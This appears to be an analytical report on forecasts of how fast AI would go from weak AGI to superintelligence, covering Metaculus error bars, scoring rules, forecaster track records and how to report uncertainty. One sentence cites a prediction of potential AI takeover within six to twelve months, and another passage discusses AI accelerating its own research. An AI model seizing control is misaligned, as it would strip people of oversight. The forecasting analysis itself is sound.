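| Metaculus question 9062, October 2026 | 357 users | Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Mixture, weighted towards recent forecasts | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 months (middle half) |
| METR pilot, 2025 | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | Chance that AI progress triples in speed for two years before 2029 | Median of each group | 20% and 8% | Orders of magnitude on several of the pilot's questions |
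| LEAP Wave 8, 2026 | Expert panel | Year when most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | Median expert | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle half) |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 survey | AI researchers | Chance that technological progress increases dramatically after HLMI | Median | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 | About 2.6 to 23 years (middle half of a fitted curve) |
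| AI Impacts, 2022 survey | AI researchers | Chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | Median | About even | 54% said about even or likelier |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 11 team members | Chance of AGI within 20 years | Geometric mean of odds without the two extremes | 32% | 10% to 70% (all answers) |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Simulation, then personal adjustment | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 40% at 3 years or more |

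## How wide the error bars are and what they contain

Metaculus's forecast range for the time between weak AGI and superintelligence was no narrower in October 2026 than two years earlier, although the number of forecasters had grown by a quarter. The table lists the forecasts by date for this question (9062) and for question 4123, which covers the time until a superintelligent oracle instead.

| Question and date | Forecasters | Median (months) | Middle half (months) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
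|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9062, November 2024 | 283 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 142 | 12 |
| 9062, July 2025 | 320 | 29.9 | 8.15 to 120 | 15 |
| 9062, October 2025 | 332 | 32.8 | 9.46 to 135 | 14 |
| 9062, October 2026 | 357 | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 14 |
| 4123, late 2024 | 231 | 19.7 | 4.47 to 119 | 27 |
| 4123, early 2025 | 233 | 19.1 | 4.99 to 97.8 | 20 |
| 4123, October 2025 | 240 | 22.4 | 5.02 to 159 | 32 |

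The bracket for question 9062 narrowed from about 129 months in Metaculus's November 2024 forecast to about 109 in its October 2026 forecast because the median fell by a third. Relative to the median, the bracket widened slightly. That change means little, because with the equivalent of about 70 independent forecasts, chance differences in who answered could typically change the ratio of the bracket's width to the median by a factor of up to 1.4.

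The bracket for 4123 is wider and much less stable. Between early and late 2025 its upper end rose from 97.8 months to 159, while the number of forecasters rose by only seven. Seven people could have caused this on their own, because Metaculus's recency weights give the newest seven of 240 forecasts about a fifth of the total weight. They would have needed to put only about 40% of their probability above 159 months. In autumn 2025 the median was 21.2 months with 239 forecasters and 22.4 with 240, a difference that a single new forecast could account for.

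The medians of the two questions also moved differently. In about September 2024, Metaculus displayed medians of 48 months for 9062 and 20.8 months for 4123 beside a related question by the user uganda, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*. By October 2025 the first median had fallen by a third and the second had risen slightly. If new evidence had convinced people that takeoff would be faster, both should have dropped, so at least part of the fall on 9062 is probably due to a change in who was forecasting or in whose forecasts were newest.

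By then the 75th percentiles were in the wrong order, at 159 months for the oracle (question 4123) and 135 for superintelligence (question 9062). An oracle should be the easier milestone, so a forecaster with consistent views would put every percentile for the oracle at or below the one for superintelligence. Metaculus showed the superintelligence figure beside the weak AGI question, which Anthony (2020) asked in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

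### From half the probability to 90%

To compare the forecast with error bars in other fields, we need a wider range than the middle half, and Metaculus doesn't publish one. A rough method is to assume that the gap is lognormal and work out the rest of the curve from the bracket. In a normal distribution the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

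σ = ln(117 / 8.45) / (2 × 0.674) ≈ 1.95

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median. Here, its ends are the median divided and multiplied by e^(1.645 × 1.95), or about 25. The range therefore runs from roughly one month to 58 years, and its upper end is about 600 times its lower end.

The fit is fairly reliable near the middle of the distribution. It gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of weak AGI and a 55% chance that it arrives within three years. Eli Lifland's adjusted figures from the AI Futures Project are 30% and 60%, although he counts from the arrival of the automated coder rather than weak AGI.

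Further out, the fit does badly. Metaculus has sometimes shown how much probability the crowd put outside the scale, which allows four tests.

| Forecast | Above the upper limit, fitted | Above the upper limit, crowd | Below one day, fitted | Below one day, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9062, November 2024 | 7.3% | 10.7% | under 0.01% | 2.1% |
| 9062, July 2025 | 6.6% | 12.1% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 4123, late 2024 | 11.6% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
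| 4123, early 2025 | 9.2% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The fit always puts too little probability in both tails. In Metaculus's July 2025 forecast, the crowd gave nearly twice the fitted chance of a gap over fifty years. On the oracle question, it gave about nine times the fitted chance of a gap under one day in late 2024, and about sixteen times in early 2025.

The logistic curves that Metaculus users draw have heavier tails, but one fitted to the July 2025 bracket still puts only 8% above fifty years. Most of the shortfall probably comes from combining forecasters who differ in how sure they are. Confident forecasters put more probability in the middle and unsure ones put more in the tails, so the combined forecast has more in both places than a single bell curve with the same quartiles. The upper tail presumably also includes people who think superintelligence may never arrive, since the scale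 has no separate option for "never".

A 90% range therefore depends heavily on what we assume about the tails. For July 2025, the simple fit gives a range of about five weeks to 66 years. If we instead draw a lognormal tail through the 75th percentile and the 12.1% figure, the upper end is about 230 years. The same method with the 25th percentile and the 1.2% figure puts the lower end at about eight days. From the published numbers, we can tell only that the 5th percentile was between one day and 8.15 months and that the 95th was beyond fifty years.

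The estimate of one month to 58 years for October 2026 is probably too narrow at both ends, unless the tails have thinned since July 2025.

### Doubt and disagreement

The law of total variance separates the two sources of width in a mixture:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. For takeoff, it makes sense to use the logarithm of the gap, so that doubling the gap counts as much as halving it.

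Forecasters A and B from the earlier example have medians of 6 and 96 months, and each one's upper quartile is twice the median. On the log scale, each therefore has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 0.674 ≈ 1.03 and a variance of about 1.06, which is also the average variance within forecasters. Their means are ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and ln 96 ≈ 4.56. Each is 1.39 from the midpoint, so the variance between forecasters is 1.39² ≈ 1.92. The total variance is 2.98, and disagreement between the forecasters accounts for about 65% of it.

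If A and B agreed on 24 months without becoming any surer, their combined bracket would shrink from about 6–96 months to 12–48 months. If each instead became certain of their own answer, disagreement would account for all of the variance, but the bracket would still be 6–96 months, almost exactly as before.

For the real crowd, the lognormal fit implies a total variance of about 3.8 in October 2026, but Metaculus publishes only the combined curve, which any split between uncertainty and disagreement could produce. If LEAP's roughly even split applied here, a typical forecaster's bracket would run from about 11 to 71 months, and so would the middle half of the forecasters' medians. A quarter of the crowd would then expect superintelligence within about 11 months of weak AGI, and another quarter would expect it to take more than about six years.

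Metaculus has each forecaster's probability curve, so it could calculate the split itself, but it would have to assume how forecasters spread their probability beyond fifty years.

The shift in the upper end on the oracle question is an indirect sign of disagreement, since a few newcomers could move it so far only if their forecasts were quite different from the existing crowd's. Question 9062 has been steadier, which could be because newcomers agree with the crowd or because new forecasts on opposite sides have cancelled out.

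Part of the width may also come from uncertainty about the date from which takeoff is measured. In the question by uganda, forecasters estimate how long the first AGI will have been online before its public debut, as judged by historians fifty years later. The median of 60 forecasts was about 1,210 hours, or 50 days. The middle half ran from 9 days to more than seven months, and nearly 17% of the probability was above 10,000 hours, about fourteen months.

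If weak AGI arrives in a similar way, a laboratory might use it for months before anyone outside knows. That delay would hardly matter for a gap of ten years, but for a gap under 8.45 months, the fastest quarter of the forecast, using the date of creation instead of the date of announcement could change the answer severalfold. A forecaster who is unsure which date will count should widen their curve, especially at the short end.

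### Whether the forecasts fit together

Adding the crowd's median gap to its median date for weak AGI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before its median date for general AI. How much these forecasts really conflict depends on how misleading it is to add medians this way.

Suppose two independent delays are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 12 months. Each has a median of 2 months, but the median of their total is 13 months, not the 4 months you get by adding the medians. This is because at least one delay lasts 12 months in five of the nine possible combinations. One long delay is enough to make the total long, and the long delays are much further above the median than the short ones are below it.

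The two takeoff forecasts have the same lopsided shape. If we assume that the date of weak AGI and the length of the gap are independent, and fit a skewed curve to each, the median date for superintelligence is near the end of 2031, almost two years later than simple addition gives and about fourteen months after the median for general AI. The quartiles for superintelligence also come after those for general AI, as they should. The middle half of the forecast runs from roughly August 2028 to late 2039 for superintelligence, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

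Independence is a strong assumption, however. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff. If the earliest dates always came with the shortest gaps, the medians would add up exactly and January 2030 would be correct. A partial link would give a date between January 2030 and the end of 2031. So the forecasts conflict only if the link is strong, and people who believe it is need some other reason, such as the robotics test, to expect general AI later than superintelligence.

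The forecasts also come from different crowds, and chance differences in who answered question 9062 could put its median as high as 38 months. Adding 38 months to the weak AGI date gives early November 2030, which matches the median for general AI. Sampling noise could therefore explain the conflict even under the assumption that makes it worst.

The fit was worse a year earlier. In October 2025, simple addition gave July 2030 for superintelligence, almost three years before the median date of June 2033 for general AI. The calculation that assumes independence gave spring 2033. The fit has since improved, mainly because the crowd now expects general AI more than two and a half years earlier, while its gap forecast has hardly changed.

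The forecasts for superintelligence and economic growth are also in tension. The gap curve implies about a 64% chance that superintelligence will exist within five years of weak AGI. But the crowd's upper quartile for world economic growth five years after AGI is only 11.6% a year, which means a 75% chance of growth below that. Since these two probabilities add up to about 139%, the forecasts together imply at least a 39% chance of a world that has superintelligence and still grows by less than 11.6% a year.

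The takeoff imagined earlier, in which factories and power stations are built slowly, would fit this forecast for a few years. The forecast is much harder to reconcile with the view that superintelligence quickly transforms everything. But the growth question has only 35 answers, and the tension may again arise because different groups of people answered the questions.

### How far the crowd moves

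In late July 2026 the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 23 August 2028. By late October it had moved almost a year earlier, to 3 September 2027.

Before that, the crowd had been moving toward later dates. The Metaculus median was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and 17 October 2027 two months later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* also finds that the Metaculus community moved its date later between 2025 and 2026, as did Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. After these shifts, the October 2026 median was within a month of the November 2024 median of 2 October 2027.

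A crowd with a bracket this wide should expect swings of this size. In late October 2025, the middle half for weak AGI ran from April 2026 to May 2031, about five years. The law of total variance also applies over time, so a consistent forecaster's variance today equals the variance they expect to have later plus the variance of their revisions in between. If the date forecast is roughly normal, the move ten months later and the move almost twelve months earlier together used up only about an eighth of the variance.

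The median gap on question 9062 has fallen from 48 months to 28.1 since autumn 2024, and each median lies well within the error bars of every other reading. The median for weak AGI moved much further, from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The ranges around the forecast dates have narrowed as the dates have moved closer. The interquartile range for the arrival of general AI spanned nearly seventeen years in October 2025 and eight and a half years in October 2026. Much of the narrowing is because the crowd expects a shorter wait. In both years, the upper quartile was about seven times as far in the future as the lower one. Relative to the wait, the crowd has become no more certain about when general AI will arrive, just as it has become no more certain about how long takeoff will last.

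The October readings may already be out of date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says many people reconsidered their timelines in November after a METR report, and complains that they should have made many of these changes months earlier. Paul Christiano, who proposed the output test for a slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

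## How well such error bars have held up

Nobody can yet compare a forecast of takeoff speed with a real takeoff. Metaculus's weak AGI question was still open on 26 October 2026, so neither gap question that starts from weak AGI could have resolved. The growth questions require output to double within a few years, and world output has been growing by about 3% a year. Any judgement about the 8.45 to 117 month bracket must therefore be based on forecasts about other things.

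Some related deadlines have passed, but they provide very little evidence. In March 2025, traders on Manifold gave a fast takeoff before 2026 a 6% chance. None happened, but someone who had given it 30% would also have expected that. On Anthony's question about weak AGI, the crowd of December 2024 put a quarter of its probability on dates before 29 October 2025. That date passed with the question still open, an outcome the forecast had given a 75% chance. By October 2025, the lower quartile on Metaculus had moved to 9 April 2026, and that date passed too. Both forecasts were about the same event, so they aren't two independent tests.

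### How the scoring rewards honest ranges

For a numeric question, Metaculus calculates a log score:

score = ln f(x)

where f(x) is the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome x. A flat curve across the whole scale has a height of about 1 and scores about 0. Thanks to the thin uniform layer under every curve, which has a height of 0.01, a forecaster who put no probability near the outcome scores −4.6 instead of minus infinity. The site also limits how sharp a curve can be, so the height can't go above about 35.

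Suppose a forecaster's real belief about the logarithm of the gap is a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. She submits a curve with the same centre but a standard deviation of *t*. Ignoring the 0.01 layer, the score she should expect is

constant − ln t − s² / (2t²)

which is highest when *t* equals *s*. If she submits a curve half as wide as her real belief, she loses 0.81 on average, and if she submits one twice as wide, she loses 0.32. She does best by being honest, and false precision costs her more than excessive caution.

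This is only true on average, though. The curve that is half as wide scores better than the calibrated one whenever the outcome lands near the centre, which happens about half the time. Telling calibrated ranges from overly narrow ones therefore takes many questions, and the result of question 9062 alone would hardly help, even if it resolved tomorrow.

The log score also gives forecasters no reason to think hard about the far tail. Metaculus records only the total probability beyond each limit, so a forecaster who put 12.1% above fifty years would get the same score whether the gap turned out to be 51 years or 500.

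### A reward spread over 128 years

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Otherwise people could game any question that can resolve early only as Yes, by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later.

This rule makes the reward tiny on question 9062, which runs from the end of 2021 to 2150. A forecaster who joined in October 2026 would not live to see her score if the question stayed open until 2150. If it resolved in January 2030, her forecast would have stood for about 2.5% of the question's scheduled life. The "Baseline" score compares a forecast with a flat curve, and its maximum on a numeric question is 183, so she could earn at most about 4.6 points. The worst possible forecast would lose her about 5.8. The median Baseline score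 on a numeric question is 14.

One AI question with this kind of schedule has already resolved. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. The question opened in July 2024, was due to close at the end of 2199, and resolved after five months. The community's Baseline score was 0.4.

The score of 0.4 was low only because of the dilution. Without it, the score would have been roughly 170, close to the maximum. Yet the outcome came six months before the lower quartile, outside the bracket. The undiluted score is so high because the forecast was compared with a flat curve covering 175 years, which almost any forecast concentrated on the next few years would have beaten. Only four people had forecast, so the miss itself means little. But high scores on questions with very long scales are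 not good evidence that the ranges were right.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In the best-known dispute about this record, an outside analysis in March 2023 found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 across all questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. About 36.5% of the AI questions had come out Yes, and a person who knew that and answered 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd.

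Metaculus replied with its own study, which used a broader definition of AI questions. The community prediction scored 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, which Metaculus argued was respectable. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse than 0.207 for any probability between about 30% and 70%. In the study's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus also suspected that AI questions are harder than most.

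Difficulty is a plausible explanation, but the scores can't confirm it. A crowd that knew little about AI and stayed near 50% would score about the same as a well-informed crowd facing questions that really were close. With 64 questions, the data are consistent with both perfect calibration and fairly large errors.

The study's 88 numeric questions are closer to takeoff forecasts. They were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecast curve implies a probability that the outcome will fall below each possible threshold, and the CRPS is the average Brier score of those probabilities. The community prediction scored 0.096, and a flat curve would have scored 0.172. Metaculus put the probability of doing this well by luck at under 0.1%.

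So the crowd knew something about where the outcomes would fall. CRPS is a weaker test of whether the error bars were the right width, because it scores the curve's position and spread together and never gets worse than 1, however confident the mistake. In the comments on the study, a co-author says the community prediction was overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. This is partly a selection effect, since any forecast looks overconfident if it is chosen because the outcome was far from it. The site's calibration chart for numeric AI questions is better evidence, and he says it shows the same problem.

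These results cover questions resolved by early 2023. Metaculus warned that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

### Forecasts made years ahead

Takeoff forecasts also look unusually far ahead. In 2023, only eight resolved Metaculus questions had forecasts from five years before the outcome. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, describes the wider evidence on long-range forecasting as thin too. Forecasters in past exercises often had weak incentives to be accurate, and there is usually no simple baseline, so it's hard to know whether the questions were easy.

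Charles Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares short-range and long-range forecasts on two sites. On PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves, Dillon analysed 47,548 predictions on 14,033 questions. Longer-range predictions appeared to be more accurate, with an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, compared with 0.162 for those less than a year ahead. The user niplav had found the same pattern in earlier data.

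People seem to ask easier questions about the distant future, such as whether a very unlikely event will happen. The distant future itself is almost certainly not easier to predict, since accuracy on a single question tends to improve as the outcome gets closer.

Dillon found that Metaculus forecasts on 798 yes-or-no questions were slightly less accurate at longer ranges, as expected. The Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts, rose from 0.151 within a year of resolution to about 0.17 at the longest ranges. Overall, the community's forecasts were underconfident. But on both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and this gap widened as the time to resolution increased.

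Dillon tried to correct for this on PredictionBook by fitting a rule to half the data and testing it on the rest. For predictions more than five years ahead, the rule turned a forecast of 50% into 32%. The corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated. Applying the same correction to a forecast of a fast takeoff would lower it a lot, based on questions that mostly had nothing to do with AI.

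### The 2022 tournament

On AI benchmarks, forecasters have tended to err in the other direction. The largest study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

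Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
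| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four events weren't independent, because rapid progress in language models drove all of them. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. It would be fairer to treat them as something between one large surprise and four small ones.

The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

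Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat extending the trend. This result is awkward for takeoff because extending a trend works well for slow-moving variables, but a fast takeoff would break sharply from the trend.

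The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which left little variation in skill to compare with beliefs. But the tournament provides no support for settling the takeoff debate by picking the forecasters with the best record on the 38 questions.

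### Surprises before and since

Forecasters were underestimating AI progress on benchmarks before the 2022 tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023, though experts did even worse. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than experts, so neither group has consistently been more accurate.

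More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that LEAP's median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress, because a new model had already reached the programming score that the expert expected for the end of 2030. But that score, 33%, was five problems out of fifteen. The previous leading models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them, so the new model added only two to the total. The problem set also changes over time.

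Error bars can hold up even when the median is wrong. Some of LEAP's superforecasters expected far higher scores than the median, so a range that reflected the panel's disagreement would have included much faster progress than the median forecast.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

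Several forecasters had expected much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a later post, Zvi says Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration that followed at about 4%. Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

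These misses bear more directly on takeoff than any benchmark score does, and the forecasters who made them had thought about takeoff for years. But these are also the misses that people wrote about, and forecasters whose ranges included a doubling had less reason to write about it. The measurement is uncertain too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Greenblatt would have been right if the true figure were 1.3, and Lifland says METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

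The acceleration also has not settled the question in METR's 2025 pilot of whether AI progress would triple in speed for two years. If one year brings 1.9 years' worth of progress, the next would have to bring about four years' worth for the two-year average to reach three. The pilot also measured progress differently, across the whole field.

### Errors that a whole crowd shares

Averaging many forecasts removes errors only if people make different ones. Suppose each forecaster's error has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The average of N forecasts then has an error of

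σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasters reduce the crowd's error to 0.61σ, seventy reduce it to 0.56σ, and an infinite number would reduce it only to 0.55σ. Question 9062 has an effective number of about 70 forecasts, so adding forecasters would hardly reduce the error if their errors are even moderately correlated.

One source of shared error is who chooses to answer. Metaculus users pick their own questions, and people who expect AI to change the world quickly may be more likely to pick one about superintelligence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters were. Neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion, even with incentives to persuade each other. A crowd with a different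 mix of the two groups would therefore give a different forecast, and debate might not close the gap.

Dillon found that less experienced forecasters on PredictionBook were more overconfident. People who had made only one prediction would have scored best if they had moved it almost halfway to 50%, while people with more than 100 would have scored best by moving theirs about 6% of the way. A question that attracts many newcomers might therefore collect many overconfident forecasts, although combining them would remove some of the overconfidence.

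Copying is a more direct cause of correlated errors, and the scoring system can reward it. Metaculus's "Peer" score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question. The community prediction beats most individuals, so someone who copies it can expect a decent score without knowing anything about the subject. Nearly everyone who answered question 9062 could have copied it. Copying makes the curves more alike, which can narrow the bracket without making the forecast more accurate.

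Forecasts also go out of date together. Few PredictionBook users revised a prediction, and three people made 51% of the updates. All 357 forecasts behind the 28.1-month figure predate METR's November report. If that report should change people's minds about takeoff, the forecasts are all out of date in the same direction, and weighting them differently can't fix that.

Long-range forecasts are especially prone to shared errors. Dillon points out that the pandemic would have affected many predictions made in 2015, whatever their subject. A person who made hundreds of ten-year forecasts today could learn much less from them than from the same number of independent forecasts, because one event could ruin most of them.

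### From benchmarks to takeoff

The tournament's results are only weak evidence that takeoff will be faster than the crowd expects, or that the bracket should be much wider.

If each probability in the tournament table is the upper tail of a bell curve, the four AI results lie 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above the centres of the superforecasters' curves. These distances average 1.4 and vary around that average by about half a standard deviation. The superforecasters' ranges would have been easily wide enough if they had shifted their curves towards faster progress. The same results lie 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.4 standard deviations above the centres of the domain experts' curves, so the experts' ranges were wide enough without a shift.

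But the superforecasters didn't know in 2022 which way they would be wrong. With the same central estimates, their ranges would have had to be about one and a half times as wide for misses of this size to be ordinary.

These corrections give very different forecasts for question 9062. If AI progresses twice as fast as the crowd expects, both before and after weak AGI, the median gap falls from 28.1 months to 14 and the bracket becomes 4.2 to 58.5 months. Its upper end is still 14 times its lower end. If the median of 28.1 months is right but the range is too narrow by the same factor as the superforecasters' ranges, the bracket widens to between about five months and twenty years.

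The gap forecast may not need to change. Forecasters can underestimate a benchmark score because AI is already further along than they thought, and still be right about how fast it will progress from then on. If weak AGI and superintelligence both arrive a year earlier than expected, the gap between them is the same. The acceleration at Anthropic is more relevant because it concerns the rate of progress, and it favours a shorter gap if it continues.

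The tournament's results on green technology may be a better guide to the growth questions than its results on AI. World output can't double in a few years unless companies build many power stations, factories and machines, and forecasters expected carbon capture to grow far faster than it did. Someone could reasonably shorten their forecast of the time to superintelligence because of the benchmark results without changing their forecast of explosive growth.

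## How to report a takeoff forecast with its uncertainty

A journalist could summarize Metaculus's October 2026 forecast as "forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after AGI". The number is correct, but nearly all the other wording could mislead readers.

The term "AGI" causes the most confusion. The 28 months to superintelligence start at weak AGI, which Metaculus defines by four tests. Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030. A reader who instead started from Metaculus's median for its more demanding "general" AI, 8 November 2030, would expect superintelligence in March 2033, and one who started from LEAP's median of 2050 would expect it in 2052.

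"Forecasters" suggests professionals, but these were 357 website users who chose to answer. "Expect" suggests an average, which would be several times larger than the median. The sentence also gives no date, and the forecast was 42 months in November 2024. Without a range, readers may assume an error of a few months either way, when the crowd gave a 50% chance that the gap would be between 8 months and nearly ten years.

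A better version is still short enough for a news story:

> In October 2026, 357 users of the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast the time between "weak" AGI, a system that passes four set tests, and the first superintelligent AI. Their combined median was 28 months, with a 50% chance that the gap would be between 8 months and nearly 10 years. An estimate from the published figures puts the chance of a gap under a year at roughly one in three. Nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of this kind against what happened.

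The chance of a gap under a year is an estimate because Metaculus's summary gives only the median and quartiles. Those show that the chance is between 25% and 50%, since a year lies between the lower quartile and the median. Assuming that the probability between those two points is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale gives

25% + 25% × ln(12 / 8.45) / ln(28.1 / 8.45) ≈ 32%

Spreading the probability evenly over months on a linear scale gives about 30% at 12 months. Anyone who has the full curve should instead read the 12-month value from it and say that they did.

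The one-in-three figure is probably more useful for planning than the median. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around a point estimate. An official can ask what her department would do with less than a year's warning, but a median of 28 months is hard to act on.

### What to include

A longer report has room for everything a reader needs to interpret the forecast.

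| What to state | Question 9062 in October 2026 | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and milestones | Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | Starting the clock at a different AGI |
| Date of the reading | October 2026 | Taking an old forecast for a current one |
| Who answered, and how many | 357 self-selected Metaculus users | Imagining a panel of experts |
| Median | 28 months | Reading it as an average or as the likeliest value |
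| Range, with its name | 8 to 117 months, middle half | Assuming that it covers 95% |
| Probability beyond the limits | 1.2% under one day and 12.1% over fifty years (July 2025) | Forgetting extreme outcomes |
| Combination rule | Average of individual curves, with more weight on recent ones | Thinking that everyone counts equally |
| Track record | None for takeoff; mixed for other AI questions | Trusting the range as if someone had tested it |

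The tail probabilities have their own date because they come from an older Metaculus reading and may have changed since.

The median doesn't need a decimal place, because chance differences in who answered could move it by several months.

"Middle half" is not always a sufficient name for a range. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's experts what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide by the end of 2030, and the median answer was 20%. Their paper has three ranges for this one forecast:

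- The median expert's own quartiles were 8% and 35%.
- The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 10% to 40%.
- The middle half of the pooled curve, which combines the experts' uncertainty with their disagreement, ran from 6.9% to 46.1%.

A writer could correctly call any of these the interquartile range. The pooled range is the closest equivalent to the Metaculus bracket on question 9062. Comparing that bracket with the median expert's own quartiles would make Metaculus users look less certain than experts, even if individuals in the two groups were equally certain.

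### How a share of experts became a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it can surpass the best human workers and finish years of research in days, weeks or months.

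The organisers then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by the end of 2030. They plan to settle the question by surveying the panel that December.

Murphy and colleagues described the answers differently in the paper they released on 10 November 2025, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum omitted even the closest-match wording and gave a 23% chance of a world in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures.

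In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard raised several objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. One was that an expert can choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without expecting everything in it to happen. Another was that the slow scenario, in which robots load dishwashers in some homes, was already ambitious and might pull people's answers upwards. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a world where progress more or less stalls.

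The objection that led to a correction was that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, her chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but not 55%. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, whatever the chance of an eruption today.

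One of the paper's authors replied that it should have mentioned the closest match, but at first he defended calling the answers probabilities. He cited research on scoring people by how well they predict what others will say, which lets organisers reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask about the panel's future votes, but it doesn't make the predicted votes a probability.

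The blogger titotal took up the argument and, Bouchard writes, convinced the institute. By 2 December the paper said that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. The institute corrected its forum post too.

An example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 15% will choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should predict is

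0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

Another expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody will otherwise, so the average share he expects is 22.5%. Their survey answers are almost the same, although he gives rapid progress two and a half times the probability she does. If they had each given the most likely share instead of the average, she would have answered 15% and he zero.

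The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the answers. Some panelists may also have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

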